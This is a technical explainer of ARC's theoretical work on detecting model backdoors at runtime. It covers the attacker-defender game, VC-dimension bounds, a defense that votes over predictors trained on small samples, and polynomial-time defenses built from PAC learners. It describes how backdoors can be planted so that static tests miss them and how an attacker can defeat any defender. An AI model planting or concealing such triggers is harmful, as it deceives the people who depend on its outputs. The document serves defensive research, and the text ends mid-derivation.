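# Learnability and backdoor defense: when relearning a function exposes its trigger

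## The game between attacker and defender

A backdoor is a modification to a machine learning model that changes its behavior on inputs that activate a secret trigger and leaves its behavior almost everywhere else unchanged. Someone who receives a model from a party they do not fully trust may want to know, before running it on a particular input, whether that input is the trigger. Learning theory, the mathematical study of how many examples and how much computation it takes to learn a function, partly answers this question. A recipient who can relearn the model's function from examples can predict what the unmodified model would have answered on the input, and can treat a disagreement as a sign of the trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), working at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), made this argument precise in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, which later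 appeared at a theoretical computer science conference (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2025).

The threat arises when one organization buys a model from another. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on applications it has held back, but this check will almost never include an input that is rare in ordinary business. The company can therefore build the classifier so that a tiny change to an application, such as in the last few bits of the requested amount, always brings approval, and then sell the instructions to applicants. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, in which a contractor delivers a model to a tax authority that classifies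 filings with 90% accuracy but accepts a fraudulent filing if the taxpayer abbreviates the street address in one particular way.

### Static and runtime detection

The bank could look for the backdoor before using the classifier. In static detection, the defender inspects a function and decides whether it has a backdoor, without considering any particular input. This would be the more useful ability, since the bank could send a bad classifier back. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved in their 2022 paper, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some training methods a malicious trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient static test will find, even with access to every weight.

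Runtime detection is a smaller task, in which the defender is given a function and one input and decides only whether that input is the trigger. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post that accompanies the paper, calls this dynamic detection. It is often enough, because an attacker gains nothing from a backdoor until somebody feeds the trigger to the model, and at that moment the defender has the trigger too. Christiano and colleagues add the condition that the attacker can modify the model only once. Runtime detection then works like an extra turn for the defender after the attacker has finished.

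Runtime defenses against backdoors existed before 2024. The paper on undetectable backdoors described one that adds random noise to the input, runs the classifier on several noisy copies and averages the answers. This method requires that the true labels vary smoothly between neighboring inputs, and that there is a known limit on how far the trigger is from the attacker's original input. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can plan a larger change. Christiano and colleagues drop both requirements. In their version, the trigger doesn't have to be close to any particular input, and the assumptions concern the kind of function involved and how the trigger arises.

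### The moves

Inputs are strings of n bits, and each function answers 0 or 1 on every input. To apply this to a modern model, ARC suggests reading the model's output one bit at a time. The functions come from a function class F, and each function in F has a written description, such as a circuit or a list of weights. Both players know F. The defender first commits to a detection strategy, and the game then proceeds as follows.

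1. The attacker, who knows the detection strategy, chooses a probability distribution D over inputs and an original function f from F.
2. A random draw from D fixes the trigger x*.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f*, which must also belong to F.
4. A fair coin decides what the defender receives: either f together with a fresh random input x from D, or f* together with x*.
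5. The defender answers "accept" or "reject".

In the fourth move, the defender receives the suspect function f' and its input x'. The defender gets the description of f', the value f'(x'), and as many labeled examples of f' as time allows. Each example pairs a random input from D with the output of f' on that input. If the attacker has tampered with f', some of these labels may be wrong, and the defender has no clean set of examples.

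The attacker has to respect a tolerance ε. A backdoored function is ε-valid if

Pr[f*(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε for x drawn from D, but f*(x*) ≠ f(x*).

So f* may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs, weighted by how often they occur, and the trigger has to be among them. Facing f and x, the defender wins by accepting. Facing f* and x*, the defender wins by rejecting, and also wins by default if f* is not ε-valid. The class F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some detection strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. Written as a single quantity, the best confidence available is

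max over strategies, min over D and f, average over x*, min over f*, of Pr[the defender wins].

The attacker minimizes twice, once outside the average over x* and once inside it. Most of the game's unusual features come from this order.

The trigger has the same distribution as an ordinary input, so the defender cannot tell from x' alone which case they are in. Any evidence must come from f' or from the relationship between f' and x'. Random guessing wins half the time, so 1/2 is the baseline for confidence. The attacker in this game chooses f* directly. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, distinguishes this from attacks through poisoned training data, where the attacker does not.

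The definition includes a trigger in half of all rounds, however common triggers are in practice. Because only the other half use ordinary inputs, a strategy with confidence 1 − δ may raise a false alarm on as many as 2δ of them. At δ = 0.01, that allows 20,000 false alarms in a million ordinary inputs, so a defender who expects triggers to be very rare would want a much smaller δ.

Threshold functions give a simple example. Read each input as a whole number, and let F consist of the functions that answer 1 on every number from some threshold upward and 0 below it. Take n = 10, so that there are 1,024 inputs, let D be uniform, and let f have its threshold at 512. With ε = 1/128, the attacker may change the answer on at most 8 inputs. If the random trigger is 600, the attacker must move the threshold above 600 to flip the answer there, which also flips the answers on the other 88 numbers from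 512 to 599. Only the 16 triggers from 504 to 519 allow a valid backdoored function, so a defender who always accepts loses only when one of those 16 comes up and the coin also lands on f*, which happens with probability 1/128. Another choice of D would not help the attacker, because under any distribution the triggers that admit a valid f* have total probability at most 2ε.

The attack is difficult because f* must belong to F. If F contained every function on 10 bits, the attacker could flip the output on input 600 without changing any other output.

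### Why the trigger comes at random, and when

The order of the second and third moves matters. If the attacker chose f* before the trigger was drawn, f and f* would differ at a random trigger with probability at most ε, so there would usually be no backdoor to find. If the attacker could choose the trigger, the defender could in general do no better than chance, as ARC explains. The attacker could find two functions that agree on most inputs and use an input on which they disagree as the trigger, and the defender would have no way to tell which function was the original.

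The draw of x* must also come after the choice of f, though this is less obvious. Christiano and colleagues give an example in which D is uniform and the class contains one function for each input, equal to 1 at that input and 0 everywhere else. Suppose the attacker sees x* before choosing either function. The attacker can then place the 1 of f at x* and the 1 of f* at an independent random point. If that point happens to be x*, the attacker moves the 1 of f elsewhere. The two functions differ on exactly 2 of the 2ⁿ inputs, so f* is ε-valid for any ε of at least 2/2ⁿ. In both the clean and backdoored cases, the defender receives a function with its 1 at a random point, plus an independent random input. The two cases have identical distributions, so no strategy beats a coin flip, however much computing it uses.

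Here the attacker has removed a backdoor. The original function was unusual at x*, and the "backdoored" function behaves there like nearly every other function in the class.

Under the actual order of moves, the same class is easy to defend. The attacker fixes f, which is 1 only at some point a, before x* is drawn. Since x* almost certainly differs from a, f(x*) = 0, so f* must be the function in the class whose 1 is at x*. The defender therefore rejects whenever f'(x') = 1. With D uniform, this rule wins with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, or 1,023 times in 1,024 for 10-bit inputs. If x* is instead drawn before the attacker chooses f, with the same class and tolerance, the defender wins only half the time.

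In effect, the attacker needs a way to insert backdoors that works at a typical input, and cannot build f around a convenient one. ARC describes the random trigger as a simple proxy for asymmetries that are harder to formalize, and it may not suit models whose bad behavior arises in ordinary training. Goldwasser and colleagues noted in a 2024 paper that their model is close to the reverse of this one. In their model, the input distribution and its labels are benign and the attacker picks x*, whereas Christiano and colleagues let the attacker pick the distribution and choose x* at random. The Goldwasser model is closer to the situation of a bank worried about one specific applicant. The Christiano model has the advantage of requiring nothing of D, and it requires only that the original function belong to F.

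### Learning a function from examples

Threshold functions and single-point functions are both very restricted classes. The standard measure of this restriction in learning theory is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d, the size of the largest set of inputs that a class shatters. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labeling them with 0s and 1s, some function in the class produces that labeling.

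For thresholds, d is 1. A threshold can give any single number either label, depending on which side of it the threshold falls. But no threshold can label 3 as 1 and 7 as 0, because a threshold that labels a number 1 also labels every larger number 1. The same is true of any two numbers, so the class shatters no pair. The single-point functions also have d = 1, because none of them labels two inputs 1. The class of all functions on n bits shatters the whole input space, so it has d = 2ⁿ. According to ARC, d for neural networks is similar to the number of parameters.

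On a shattered set, the attacker can change the function's value at one point without changing it at any other point in the set, which threshold functions do not allow. A large VC dimension therefore gives the attacker a large set on which to make such changes.

In probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, a learner receives random examples of an unknown function f from a class F and must produce a hypothesis, a function that imitates f. The learner fixes an error α and a failure probability β in advance. F is PAC learnable if, for every distribution D over inputs and every f in F, the learner has probability at least 1 − β of producing a hypothesis that disagrees with f on at most a share α of inputs drawn from D. Efficient PAC learning also requires the learner to run in time polynomial in n, 1/α and 1/β, and the hypothesis to be quick to evaluate.

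Kaneko restates the classical bounds on the number of examples. Up to constant factors,

(d·log(1/α) + log(1/β)) / α

examples are enough, and in the worst case no learner can manage with fewer than

(d + log(1/β)) / α.

The number of examples needed thus grows in proportion to d, and halving the error roughly doubles it. Both bounds concern only this number. Finding a function that fits the examples can still take exponential time, so efficient learnability is a stricter condition.

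The parameter α and the tolerance ε are easy to confuse because each is a share of inputs on which two functions may differ. The learner can set α as small as the available time allows. The tolerance ε limits the attacker, and a smaller ε makes defense easier.

A runtime defender needs only the label f(x') rather than a whole hypothesis. In the clean case f'(x') equals f(x'), and in the backdoored case the two differ if f* is valid. With outputs limited to 0 and 1, a defender who knows f(x') can tell which case holds. The defender can therefore use a prediction strategy, an algorithm that receives random examples of a function and one further input, and guesses the function's value on that input. Its sample size is the largest number of examples it ever draws. Its error rate is the probability of a wrong guess, taken over the examples, the new input and any randomness in the algorithm.

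For thresholds, a good strategy is to answer 1 if the new number is at least as large as some example labeled 1, and 0 otherwise. To bound its error rate, we can take m random numbers with their correct labels and hide one label at a time. The strategy guesses every hidden label correctly except possibly that of the smallest number labeled 1, so it makes at most one mistake in m attempts. Since all m numbers come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to have been the new input, so the error rate from m − 1 examples is at most 1/m.

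In 1994, Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth proved a similar result for any class of VC dimension d. They showed that some prediction strategy uses m − 1 examples and errs with probability at most d/m, whatever the distribution. *A Novel Data-Dependent Learning Paradigm for Large Hypothesis Classes* (2025) gives the bound in the same leave-one-out form as the threshold argument, as an error of d/(n + 1) from n examples. The 1994 algorithm predicts each new input separately, so its guesses may not match any single function in F. According to *Adversarial Online Classification with a Preview* (2026), this freedom lets it avoid limits on learners that must pick one function from the class. Christiano and colleagues build their first defense on prediction strategies partly because the bound d/m lacks the logarithmic factor in the PAC bound.

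### What the defender may look at

The weakest form of access to a suspect function f' is random examples, where the defender sees the outputs of f' on inputs drawn from D. With query access, also called black-box access, the defender can choose the inputs, including ones that D would almost never produce, but still sees only the outputs. With white-box access, the defender has the function's full description, such as its code or weights, and can study how it computes its outputs.

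In the game, the defender has the full description of f' and random examples. The description lets the defender run f' on any input, so the defender doesn't also need query access. The examples are provided separately because the description need not reveal anything about D, which the attacker chose.

Stronger access to the suspect function f' is of limited help to the defender, because even perfect knowledge of f' does not reveal the original function f. In the 10-bit threshold class, a defender with query access can find the threshold of f' exactly by binary search, in about ten queries. But if the attacker moved the threshold from 512 to 520, the search returns 520, which the description of f' already contained.

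Queries help when they let the defender avoid the input in question. In the 2024 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate this with a program that adds and subtracts modulo a fixed number and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y without giving the program the original question, the defender picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results. Each call is wrong about 15% of the time, so a round of three calls fails at most about 45% of the time, and a majority vote over many rounds makes the error tiny. Their defenses for models extend this trick. They require only query access, tolerate noisy labels, and in some cases also use correctly labeled data, which the defender in the game of Christiano and colleagues never gets.

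The two papers also define success differently. The 2024 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues requires only a label that is accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not the model has a backdoor. Christiano and colleagues in effect require the exact value of f at x'. A PAC learner or a prediction strategy tries to get that value from random examples alone, so a defense that relies on one never has to inspect the function description it holds.

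## Relearning the function and taking a vote

Suppose that the defender has unlimited computing time, so that only the information in the examples limits them. For this defender, Christiano and colleagues found the best possible confidence for every function class, up to a constant factor. Their Theorem 4.1 gives it as

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where d is the VC dimension, ε is the tolerance, and Θ(dε) denotes a quantity that stays between two fixed multiples of dε as d grows. The 1/2 is the baseline from random guessing. The proof supplies the multiples. One detection strategy wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε, and no strategy can guarantee more than 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, unless that figure is below 1/2. The defender can therefore approach certainty only when ε is small compared with 1/d, and in that case relearning the function from examples is enough.

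No real defender has unlimited time, but ARC considers the case worth studying because a slow algorithm may have a fast approximation that works well. For example, stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, approximates a slow optimal learner. The next section covers defenders who must finish in polynomial time.

### Labels from the suspect function

The defender wants to know f(x'), but the labels in the examples come from f'. If f' is the backdoored function f*, each label is wrong with probability at most ε. The defender can't filter out the wrong labels, because f* also belongs to F and so all its labels are consistent with a function in the class.

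A defender with labels from f itself, perhaps saved before anyone could tamper with the function, could do much better. A prediction strategy can use m − 1 such examples to guess f(x') with an error rate of at most d/m, whether or not the suspect function has a backdoor. The defender then rejects if the guess differs from f'(x'), and wins with probability at least 1 − d/m. This approaches 1 as m grows for any ε, even ε = 1, where the attacker may change the function on every input, because f* has no influence on what the defender learns.

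A very large sample is useless if its labels come from the suspect function f', because it would eventually include the trigger x* with its altered label f*(x*). The prediction would then always match f'(x'), so the defender would accept every input and win only half the time. The defender needs enough examples to learn the general behavior of f', but few enough that the sample probably misses every input where the attacker changed the label.

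For example, take the whole numbers from 0 to 2⁴⁰ − 1, about 1.1 trillion of them. Let F contain every threshold function and every function that differs from a threshold function at exactly one number. The threshold functions alone have d = 1, while F has d = 3. On any three numbers in increasing order, threshold functions produce the labelings 000, 001, 011 and 111, and each of the other four labelings is one change away from one of these. On four numbers, the labeling 1100 is at least two changes away from every threshold labeling, so F shatters no set of four.

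Let D be uniform and let f be a plain threshold function. Allowing one flipped point lets the attacker flip the answer at nearly any trigger without changing it elsewhere, which plain thresholds did not allow. This changes the answer on one input in 1.1 trillion. The attacker can also shift the threshold by about 220 million places and stay within ε = 0.0002.

### The predictor

The defense uses the Haussler–Littlestone–Warmuth prediction strategy, also called the one-inclusion graph algorithm after the graph it builds from the possible labelings. In *Shifting, One-Inclusion Mistake Bounds and Tight Multiclass Expected Risk Bounds*, Rubinstein, Bartlett and Rubinstein describe roughly these steps.

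1. Put the m − 1 example inputs together with the new input, and list every labeling of these m inputs that some function in F produces.
2. Connect two labelings with an edge if they differ on exactly one of the m inputs.
3. Give every edge a direction, chosen so that the largest number of edges leaving any single labeling is as small as possible.
4. Find the labelings that agree with the m − 1 known labels. If there is only one, it determines the guess. If there are two, they differ only on the new input, so an edge connects them, and the guess comes from the labeling that the edge points to.

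For plain thresholds and three numbers, the four labelings 111, 011, 001 and 000 form a chain. If every edge points toward the labeling with fewer 1s, at most one edge leaves each labeling. This gives the threshold predictor described earlier, which answers 1 only when the new number is at least as large as some example labeled 1.

As with thresholds, hiding one label at a time gives the error rate. Let v be the correct labeling of all m inputs. The guess for a hidden label is wrong exactly when v has an edge for that input that points away from v, so hiding each label in turn produces as many mistakes as there are edges leaving v. The edge directions do not depend on which of the m inputs is the new one, so if at most d edges leave any labeling, the error rate is at most d/m.

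The main step in showing that such directions always exist is to prove that the graph has at most d times as many edges as labelings. Rubinstein and colleagues give Haussler's proof, which uses a technique called shifting. Each labeling is a string of 0s and 1s. A shift picks one position and, in every string that has a 1 there, changes it to a 0 unless the resulting string is already in the set. This keeps the number of strings the same, never reduces the number of edges, and never increases the VC dimension.

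We repeat the operation at all positions until nothing changes. Replacing any 1 with a 0 then gives another string in the set. If a string has k ones, the set therefore contains all 2ᵏ strings obtained by changing some of those ones to zeros. The set shatters those k positions, so k is at most d. Every edge connects a string to another with one fewer 1, so the number of edges is at most d times the number of strings. Any subset of the labelings also has VC dimension at most d, so the same limit applies to every part of the graph. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth used this limit and a network flow argument to show that the edges can be directed so that at most d leave each labeling.

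The search for these directions takes exponential time, which is why the defense in this form needs an unlimited defender.

### How many examples to draw

A sample is contaminated if it includes at least one input on which f* and f disagree. With an uncontaminated sample, the predictor receives the labels that f would have given, so its guess is as good as if the defender had access to f. The chance of drawing a contaminated sample is at most (m − 1)ε. For the class with one flipped point, when ε = 0.0002 and the attacker uses the whole tolerance, sample size has the following effect.

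| Examples per guess | Chance that the sample is contaminated | Largest error rate with correct labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 2.0% | 2.97% |
| 1,000 | 18.1% | 0.30% |
| 5,000 | 63.2% | 0.06% |
| 30,000 | 99.8% | 0.01% |

A defender with clean labels could use 30,000 examples or more. If the labels come from f', nearly every sample of that size is contaminated, so the guarantee for the predictor no longer applies to f.

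A defender who makes only one guess has to compromise in choosing m. The guess is wrong with probability at most d/m in the clean case and at most d/m + (m − 1)ε in the backdoored case. Averaged over the two cases, the defender loses with probability at most d/m + (m − 1)ε/2. This bound is smallest when m is near √(2d/ε), where it is about √(2dε). In the example, that means 173 examples and a loss rate of up to 3.5%. Because the bound grows with the square root of dε, it is much larger than the theorem's 15dε when dε is small.

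### The vote

A defender can do better by making many guesses, each from its own sample. Christiano and colleagues propose the following strategy for a defender given f' and x'.

1. Let m be the whole number just above 1/(5ε).
2. Draw m − 1 fresh examples of f' from D, and use the predictor to guess the label of x'.
3. Repeat this r times with independent samples.
4. Reject if more than half of the guesses differ from f'(x'), and accept otherwise.

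In the clean case, f' is f and there is no contamination. Each guess is wrong with probability at most d/m, so the average share of wrong guesses is at most d/m. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative reaches t times its average with probability at most 1/t. The share of wrong guesses therefore reaches one half with probability at most 2d/m, which bounds the false alarm rate.

In the backdoored case, the defender misses the trigger if at least half of the guesses are wrong about f(x*). A guess can be wrong because its sample was contaminated or because the predictor would have failed even with labels from f. So if at least half of the guesses are wrong, at least a quarter of all guesses come from contaminated samples, or at least a quarter are guesses on which the predictor would have failed anyway.

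On average, the share of guesses on which the predictor would have failed anyway is at most d/m. By Markov's inequality, this share reaches a quarter with probability at most 4d/m.

The choice of m keeps (m − 1)ε at or below 1/5, so each sample is contaminated with probability at most 20%. The samples are independent, which allows a much stronger tool, Hoeffding's inequality. It bounds the probability that the average of r independent yes-or-no trials exceeds its expected value by some margin. Here the margin is 1/4 − 1/5 = 1/20, and the probability is at most exp(−2 · (1/20)² · r) = exp(−r/200). The total chance of a miss is therefore at most

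4d/m + exp(−r/200).

The coin makes both cases equally likely, so the defender wins with probability at least

1 − 3d/m − ½·exp(−r/200).

Since m is larger than 1/(5ε), 3d/m is smaller than 15dε. With enough guesses, the exponential term becomes smaller than the difference between 15dε and 3d/m, so the defender wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε.

Taking more guesses can reduce the harm from contamination as far as the defender likes, because each guess uses a new sample. It can't do the same for the predictor's errors, because x' is the same in every guess. If x' is right next to the threshold of f, most samples of 1,000 numbers leave a wide gap around it, and the predictor may make the same mistake nearly every time. To reduce that risk, the defender needs more examples per guess, but contamination limits how many they can use.

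The proof also depends on the trigger being random. The bound d/m holds on average over inputs drawn from D, and it applies to x* because x* is drawn from D after the attacker fixes f. An attacker who could choose x* would pick an input where the predictor usually fails on f's own labels, and the vote would then be wrong even without contamination.

ARC calls the strategy "distillation plus ensembling". Distillation means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one. Christiano and colleagues also describe the strategy as a form of regularization, a general term for methods that favor ordinary functions over strange ones. When ε is much smaller than 1/d, the attacker can only plant a backdoor at the trigger by using a function that is strange for its class. A new function learned from a small sample of that function's outputs will agree with it on almost all inputs, but will usually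 lack the strange behavior.

### The example in numbers

For the class of thresholds with one flipped point, d = 3 and ε = 0.0002, so 1/(5ε) is 1,000 and m is 1,001. Each guess uses 1,000 examples and has at most a 20% chance of being contaminated. The predictor's error rate is at most 3/1,001, or 0.3%. With r = 2,000 guesses, the exponential term is less than 0.005%. The false alarm rate is then at most 0.6% and the miss rate at most about 1.2%, so the defender wins at least about 99.1% of the time. The procedure evaluates f' two million times, in a space of 1.1 trillion inputs.

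For a bank with a million ordinary applications, a false alarm rate of 0.6% could mean as many as 6,000 flagged customers. These are upper bounds, and the defender would do better against most attacks on this class because the proof counts every contaminated guess as wrong. If the attacker has shifted the threshold slightly and the trigger is far from it, a few wrong labels near the threshold will probably not affect the guess at the trigger.

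The 2,000 guesses are also more than the vote needs to overcome contamination. They come from the narrow margin between 20% and 25% in the proof. To see how quickly a vote works against contamination alone, suppose that each guess has a 20% chance of contamination, that contaminated guesses are always wrong, and that all the others are right. A single guess then fails 20% of the time. A majority of 11 guesses fails only when six or more are contaminated, and the probability of that is

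Σ C(11, k) · 0.2ᵏ · 0.8¹¹⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 6 to 11,

which is about 1.2%. With 25 guesses it is about 0.04%.

The vote also protects against samples that are bad by chance. The error rate d/m is an average over samples, and the predictor can do much worse on a few of them. *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal* (Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2022) shows this with the class of functions that equal 1 on at most one input. In its example, the sample has n examples, the true function is 0 everywhere, and D is uniform over 2n inputs. The paper directs the edges so that no labeling has too many edges leaving it, but the wrong guesses all fall on a few samples. At least about one sample in 2n + 1 then leads to a wrong guess on half of all inputs. This disproved Warmuth's conjecture that the algorithm is always reliable with high probability as well as on average.

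A defender who relied on one sample would be exposed to this problem. In the vote, each guess uses a different sample, so a bad sample affects only one guess. The proof requires only the average error rate, so it works for every valid choice of directions, including the unfavorable ones that Aden-Ali and colleagues constructed. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth also ran their algorithm several times on separate parts of a sample to make it more reliable.

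### Where the vote comes from

Voting over small samples comes from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker alters part of a training set. Levine and Feizi (2020), and soon afterwards Jia, Cao and Gong, trained many models on different parts or random subsamples of the data and took the majority answer. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, combined such a vote with the Haussler–Littlestone–Warmuth predictor, and Christiano and colleagues modeled their proof closely on that paper's.

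The adaptation changes how the wrong labels arise. In the poisoning setting, the learner must divide a fixed training set among the voters, and the attacker knows the target input and chooses which examples to alter. In the backdoor game, the defender can produce as many examples as they want by running f', and each one is wrong independently with probability at most ε. The attacker chooses where f* differs from f but doesn't control which inputs the defender draws. Because the errors are independent, Hoeffding's inequality applies.

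In a more recent and seemingly relevant paper on voting, *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, Montasser (2026) studies bagging, which draws many random samples with replacement from a single training set, trains a learner on each, and takes a majority vote. Montasser proves that bagging can learn any class of finite VC dimension even if an adversary may change each test input within a known set of perturbations. With n training examples, the error is of order d/n, where d is the VC dimension, and the number of voters depends on a related measure called the dual VC dimension.

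The proof shares a step with the one above. Montasser shows that only a small share of the learners are wrong on a typical test input, then uses Markov's inequality to bound the probability that half of them are. But the theorem assumes that all training labels are correct, so it does not address contamination. The sampling scheme would also suit the backdoor game poorly. A sample of t examples drawn with replacement from a set of t contains any particular example about 63% of the time, so a single wrong label early in the training set could reach most of the voters. With fresh samples, each wrong label reaches only one voter.

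The same paper reports that, in ordinary PAC learning with clean labels, a majority vote of only three independently trained learners achieves the best possible order of error. Three would be too few here, because if each sample is contaminated with probability 20%, at least two of the three are contaminated 10.4% of the time.

### A limit on every defense

The other half of Theorem 4.1 is an attack that works against any strategy, including those that read the description of f'. The attacker takes a set S of d inputs that F shatters and chooses one input s in S. D gives probability ε to each of the other d − 1 inputs and the remaining 1 − (d − 1)ε to s. If (d − 1)ε is more than 1, the attacker instead makes D uniform over the other d − 1 inputs.

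For each labeling of S that assigns 0 to s, the attacker fixes one function in F that produces it, then picks f at random from these 2ᵈ⁻¹ functions. If the trigger x* is not s, the attacker sets f* to the function in this set that agrees with f on all of S except at x*. This f* differs from f only on an input with probability at most ε, so it is ε-valid. If the trigger is s, the attacker sets f* equal to f, and the defender wins by default.

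The defender cannot distinguish the two cases on any input other than s. The labels of f on the other d − 1 inputs are distributed like independent fair coin flips. Reversing one of them gives another sequence of independent fair coin flips, which carries no information about which label the attacker reversed. So f* together with x* has exactly the same distribution as f together with a random input other than s. The function's description and examples also have the same distribution in both cases, because the attacker always uses the same function for the same labeling.

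On s the defender can accept and always win. On the other inputs, no strategy wins more than half the time. The overall probability of winning is therefore at most

[1 − (d − 1)ε] + ½·(d − 1)ε = 1 − (d − 1)ε/2.

This is an average over the random choice of f. In the game, the attacker chooses f, and at least one function on the list must be at least as bad for the defender as the average.

In the class of thresholds with one flipped point, the attacker could use the numbers 3, 7 and 20. D gives probability 0.0002 each to 7 and 20, and the rest to 3. The four functions on the list are all 0 at 3 and cover every combination of answers at 7 and 20. If the trigger is 7, the attacker reverses the answer there and leaves the one at 20 alone. The defender can learn f(7) from examples only by drawing 7, since both answers at 7 are compatible with any answers at 3 and 20. In the backdoored case, every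 example of 7 has the wrong label.

For this class and tolerance, the limit is 99.98%. The vote guarantees 99.1%, so the best possible failure rate is between 0.02% and 0.9%. For large d, the two bounds on the failure rate differ by a factor of about 30. For d = 1, the limit is uninformative because (d − 1)ε/2 is 0. This is one reason Christiano and colleagues state the theorem for growing d.

Part of the gap comes from numbers chosen for convenience in the proof. If the defender uses about 0.3/ε examples per guess and an unlimited number of guesses, the same argument gives a failure rate of about 11.7dε instead of 15dε. A better predictor would not help much more, because Li, Long and Srinivasan proved in *The one-inclusion graph algorithm is near-optimal for the prediction model of learning* that the Haussler–Littlestone–Warmuth bound is within a factor of 1 + o(1) of the best possible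 for any algorithm. Hanneke and colleagues also left a large gap between the constants in their poisoning result and listed closing it as an open problem.

The tolerance ε has to shrink as fast as the class grows, and the constants matter little here. When d is one million, no defender can do better than a coin flip against the attack if ε is one in 999,999 or more. The vote is certain to beat a coin flip only when ε is below one in 30 million, and guaranteeing 99% confidence requires an ε of about one in 1.5 billion.

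## From learnability to a defense in polynomial time

The voting defense relies on a graph with one point for every labeling that F can produce on m inputs, and for many classes this graph is far too large to write down. One such class is the conjunctions over n yes-or-no variables. A conjunction answers 1 when every condition on a fixed list holds, such as "x₁ is 1 and x₃ is 0", and 0 otherwise. On the n inputs that contain exactly one 0, a conjunction that requires some set of variables to be 1 answers 0 if the single 0 falls in that set and 1 if it doesn't. Every labeling of these n inputs therefore comes from some conjunction, so d is at least n and the graph has 2ⁿ points, which is about 10³⁰ for 100 variables.

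The next step is to assign directions to the edges, and *Towards a Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Generalization* (2021) describes a version of this step as computationally easy. The exponential running time therefore seems to come from the size of the graph. A defender with limited time needs a way to predict f(x') without listing the labelings.

### Efficient defendability

Christiano and colleagues call a class F efficiently defendable if there is a polynomial p such that, for every δ > 0 and every ε between 0 and 1/p(n, 1/δ), some detection strategy wins the game with probability at least 1 − δ and runs in time polynomial in n and 1/δ.

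The definition needs the limit 1/p on ε because the attack on shattered inputs prevents any strategy from guaranteeing confidence above 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, however long it runs. To reach confidence 1 − δ, the defender needs ε ≤ 2δ/(d − 1). A class with d ≥ 2 could never satisfy a definition that required a defense at every ε.

The defender's running time must not depend on ε, so the defender must finish just as quickly whether f* differs from f on one of the 2ⁿ inputs or on just under 1/p of them.

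A polynomially small tolerance ε is always enough for a defender with unlimited computing time. Christiano and colleagues assume that each function in F has a description of polynomial length R bits, so F contains at most 2ᴿ functions. Shattering d inputs takes 2ᵈ functions, so d is at most R. The original vote therefore reaches confidence 1 − δ whenever ε is below δ/(15R). So if a class is not efficiently defendable, the reason must be computing time, because the examples contain enough information.

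### Replacing the predictor with a learner

Corollary 5.2 of the paper states that every efficiently PAC learnable class is efficiently defendable. The proof keeps the vote and replaces the graph-based predictor with a PAC learner.

The defender sets both the learner's error α and its failure probability β to δ/12. Let M be the number of examples the learner then draws, which is polynomial in n and 1/δ. Suppose for now that all the labels come from f. The learner returns a bad hypothesis with probability at most δ/12, and a good hypothesis is wrong on at most a δ/12 fraction of inputs, so the learner's prediction on a new input from D is wrong with probability at most δ/6.

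The vote then runs as before. For each guess, the defender trains the learner on M fresh examples of f' and evaluates the resulting hypothesis h at x'. The defender makes r guesses, where r is the smallest whole number above 200·ln(1/δ).

Take p = 5M. If ε is below 1/p, each sample is contaminated with probability less than 1/5, as in the original vote. The same two inequalities then apply, with δ/6 in place of d/m. The false alarm rate is at most 2·δ/6 = δ/3. The miss rate is at most 4·δ/6 + exp(−r/200), which is less than 2δ/3 + δ. The defender loses with the average of these probabilities, which is less than

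½ · (δ/3 + 2δ/3 + δ) = δ.

The procedure runs the learner r times and evaluates f' on rM inputs, so it takes polynomial time. M depends on n and δ but not on ε, so a more cautious attacker doesn't slow the defender down.

The two definitions fit together because both require success for every D and every f in F. The defender only needs the value of the hypothesis h at x', so h doesn't have to belong to F, which leaves a lot of freedom in choosing a learner. The textbook chapter *Occam's Razor* shows that, under suitable conditions, any algorithm that always finds a short hypothesis consistent with its sample is a PAC learner. By the corollary, a fast algorithm of this kind also gives a defense. Christiano and colleagues also construct classes that are defendable but not learnable, so the converse is false.

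The learner has a practical advantage over the graph, which the defender must rebuild for every new input. The defender can train all r hypotheses when the function arrives, store them, and check each later input by evaluating them.

### Conjunctions of twenty variables

*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) surveys which Boolean classes have efficient learners and uses conjunctions as its first illustration. The usual learner for conjunctions is the elimination algorithm, which Juba and Everett (2015) present in the second lecture of *Theory of Artificial Intelligence & Machine Learning*. It starts with all 2n conditions, "xᵢ is 1" and "xᵢ is 0" for each of the n variables. For each example labeled 1, it deletes every condition that the example violates. It ignores examples labeled 0 and returns the conjunction of the remaining conditions.

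Suppose there are four variables and f is "x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 0". The input 1100 has label 1 and leaves the conditions x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1, x₃ = 0 and x₄ = 0. The input 1001 also has label 1 and removes the conditions on x₂ and x₄. The remaining conjunction is f.

The algorithm never deletes a condition that belongs to f, so it can only go wrong by keeping too many. Call an extra condition bad if an input drawn from D has the label 1 and violates the condition with probability above α/(2n). If no bad condition survives, the 2n conditions together cause an error of at most α. A bad condition survives M examples with probability at most (1 − α/(2n))ᴹ. Adding this up over 2n conditions shows that

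M = (2n/α)·(ln(2n) + ln(1/β))

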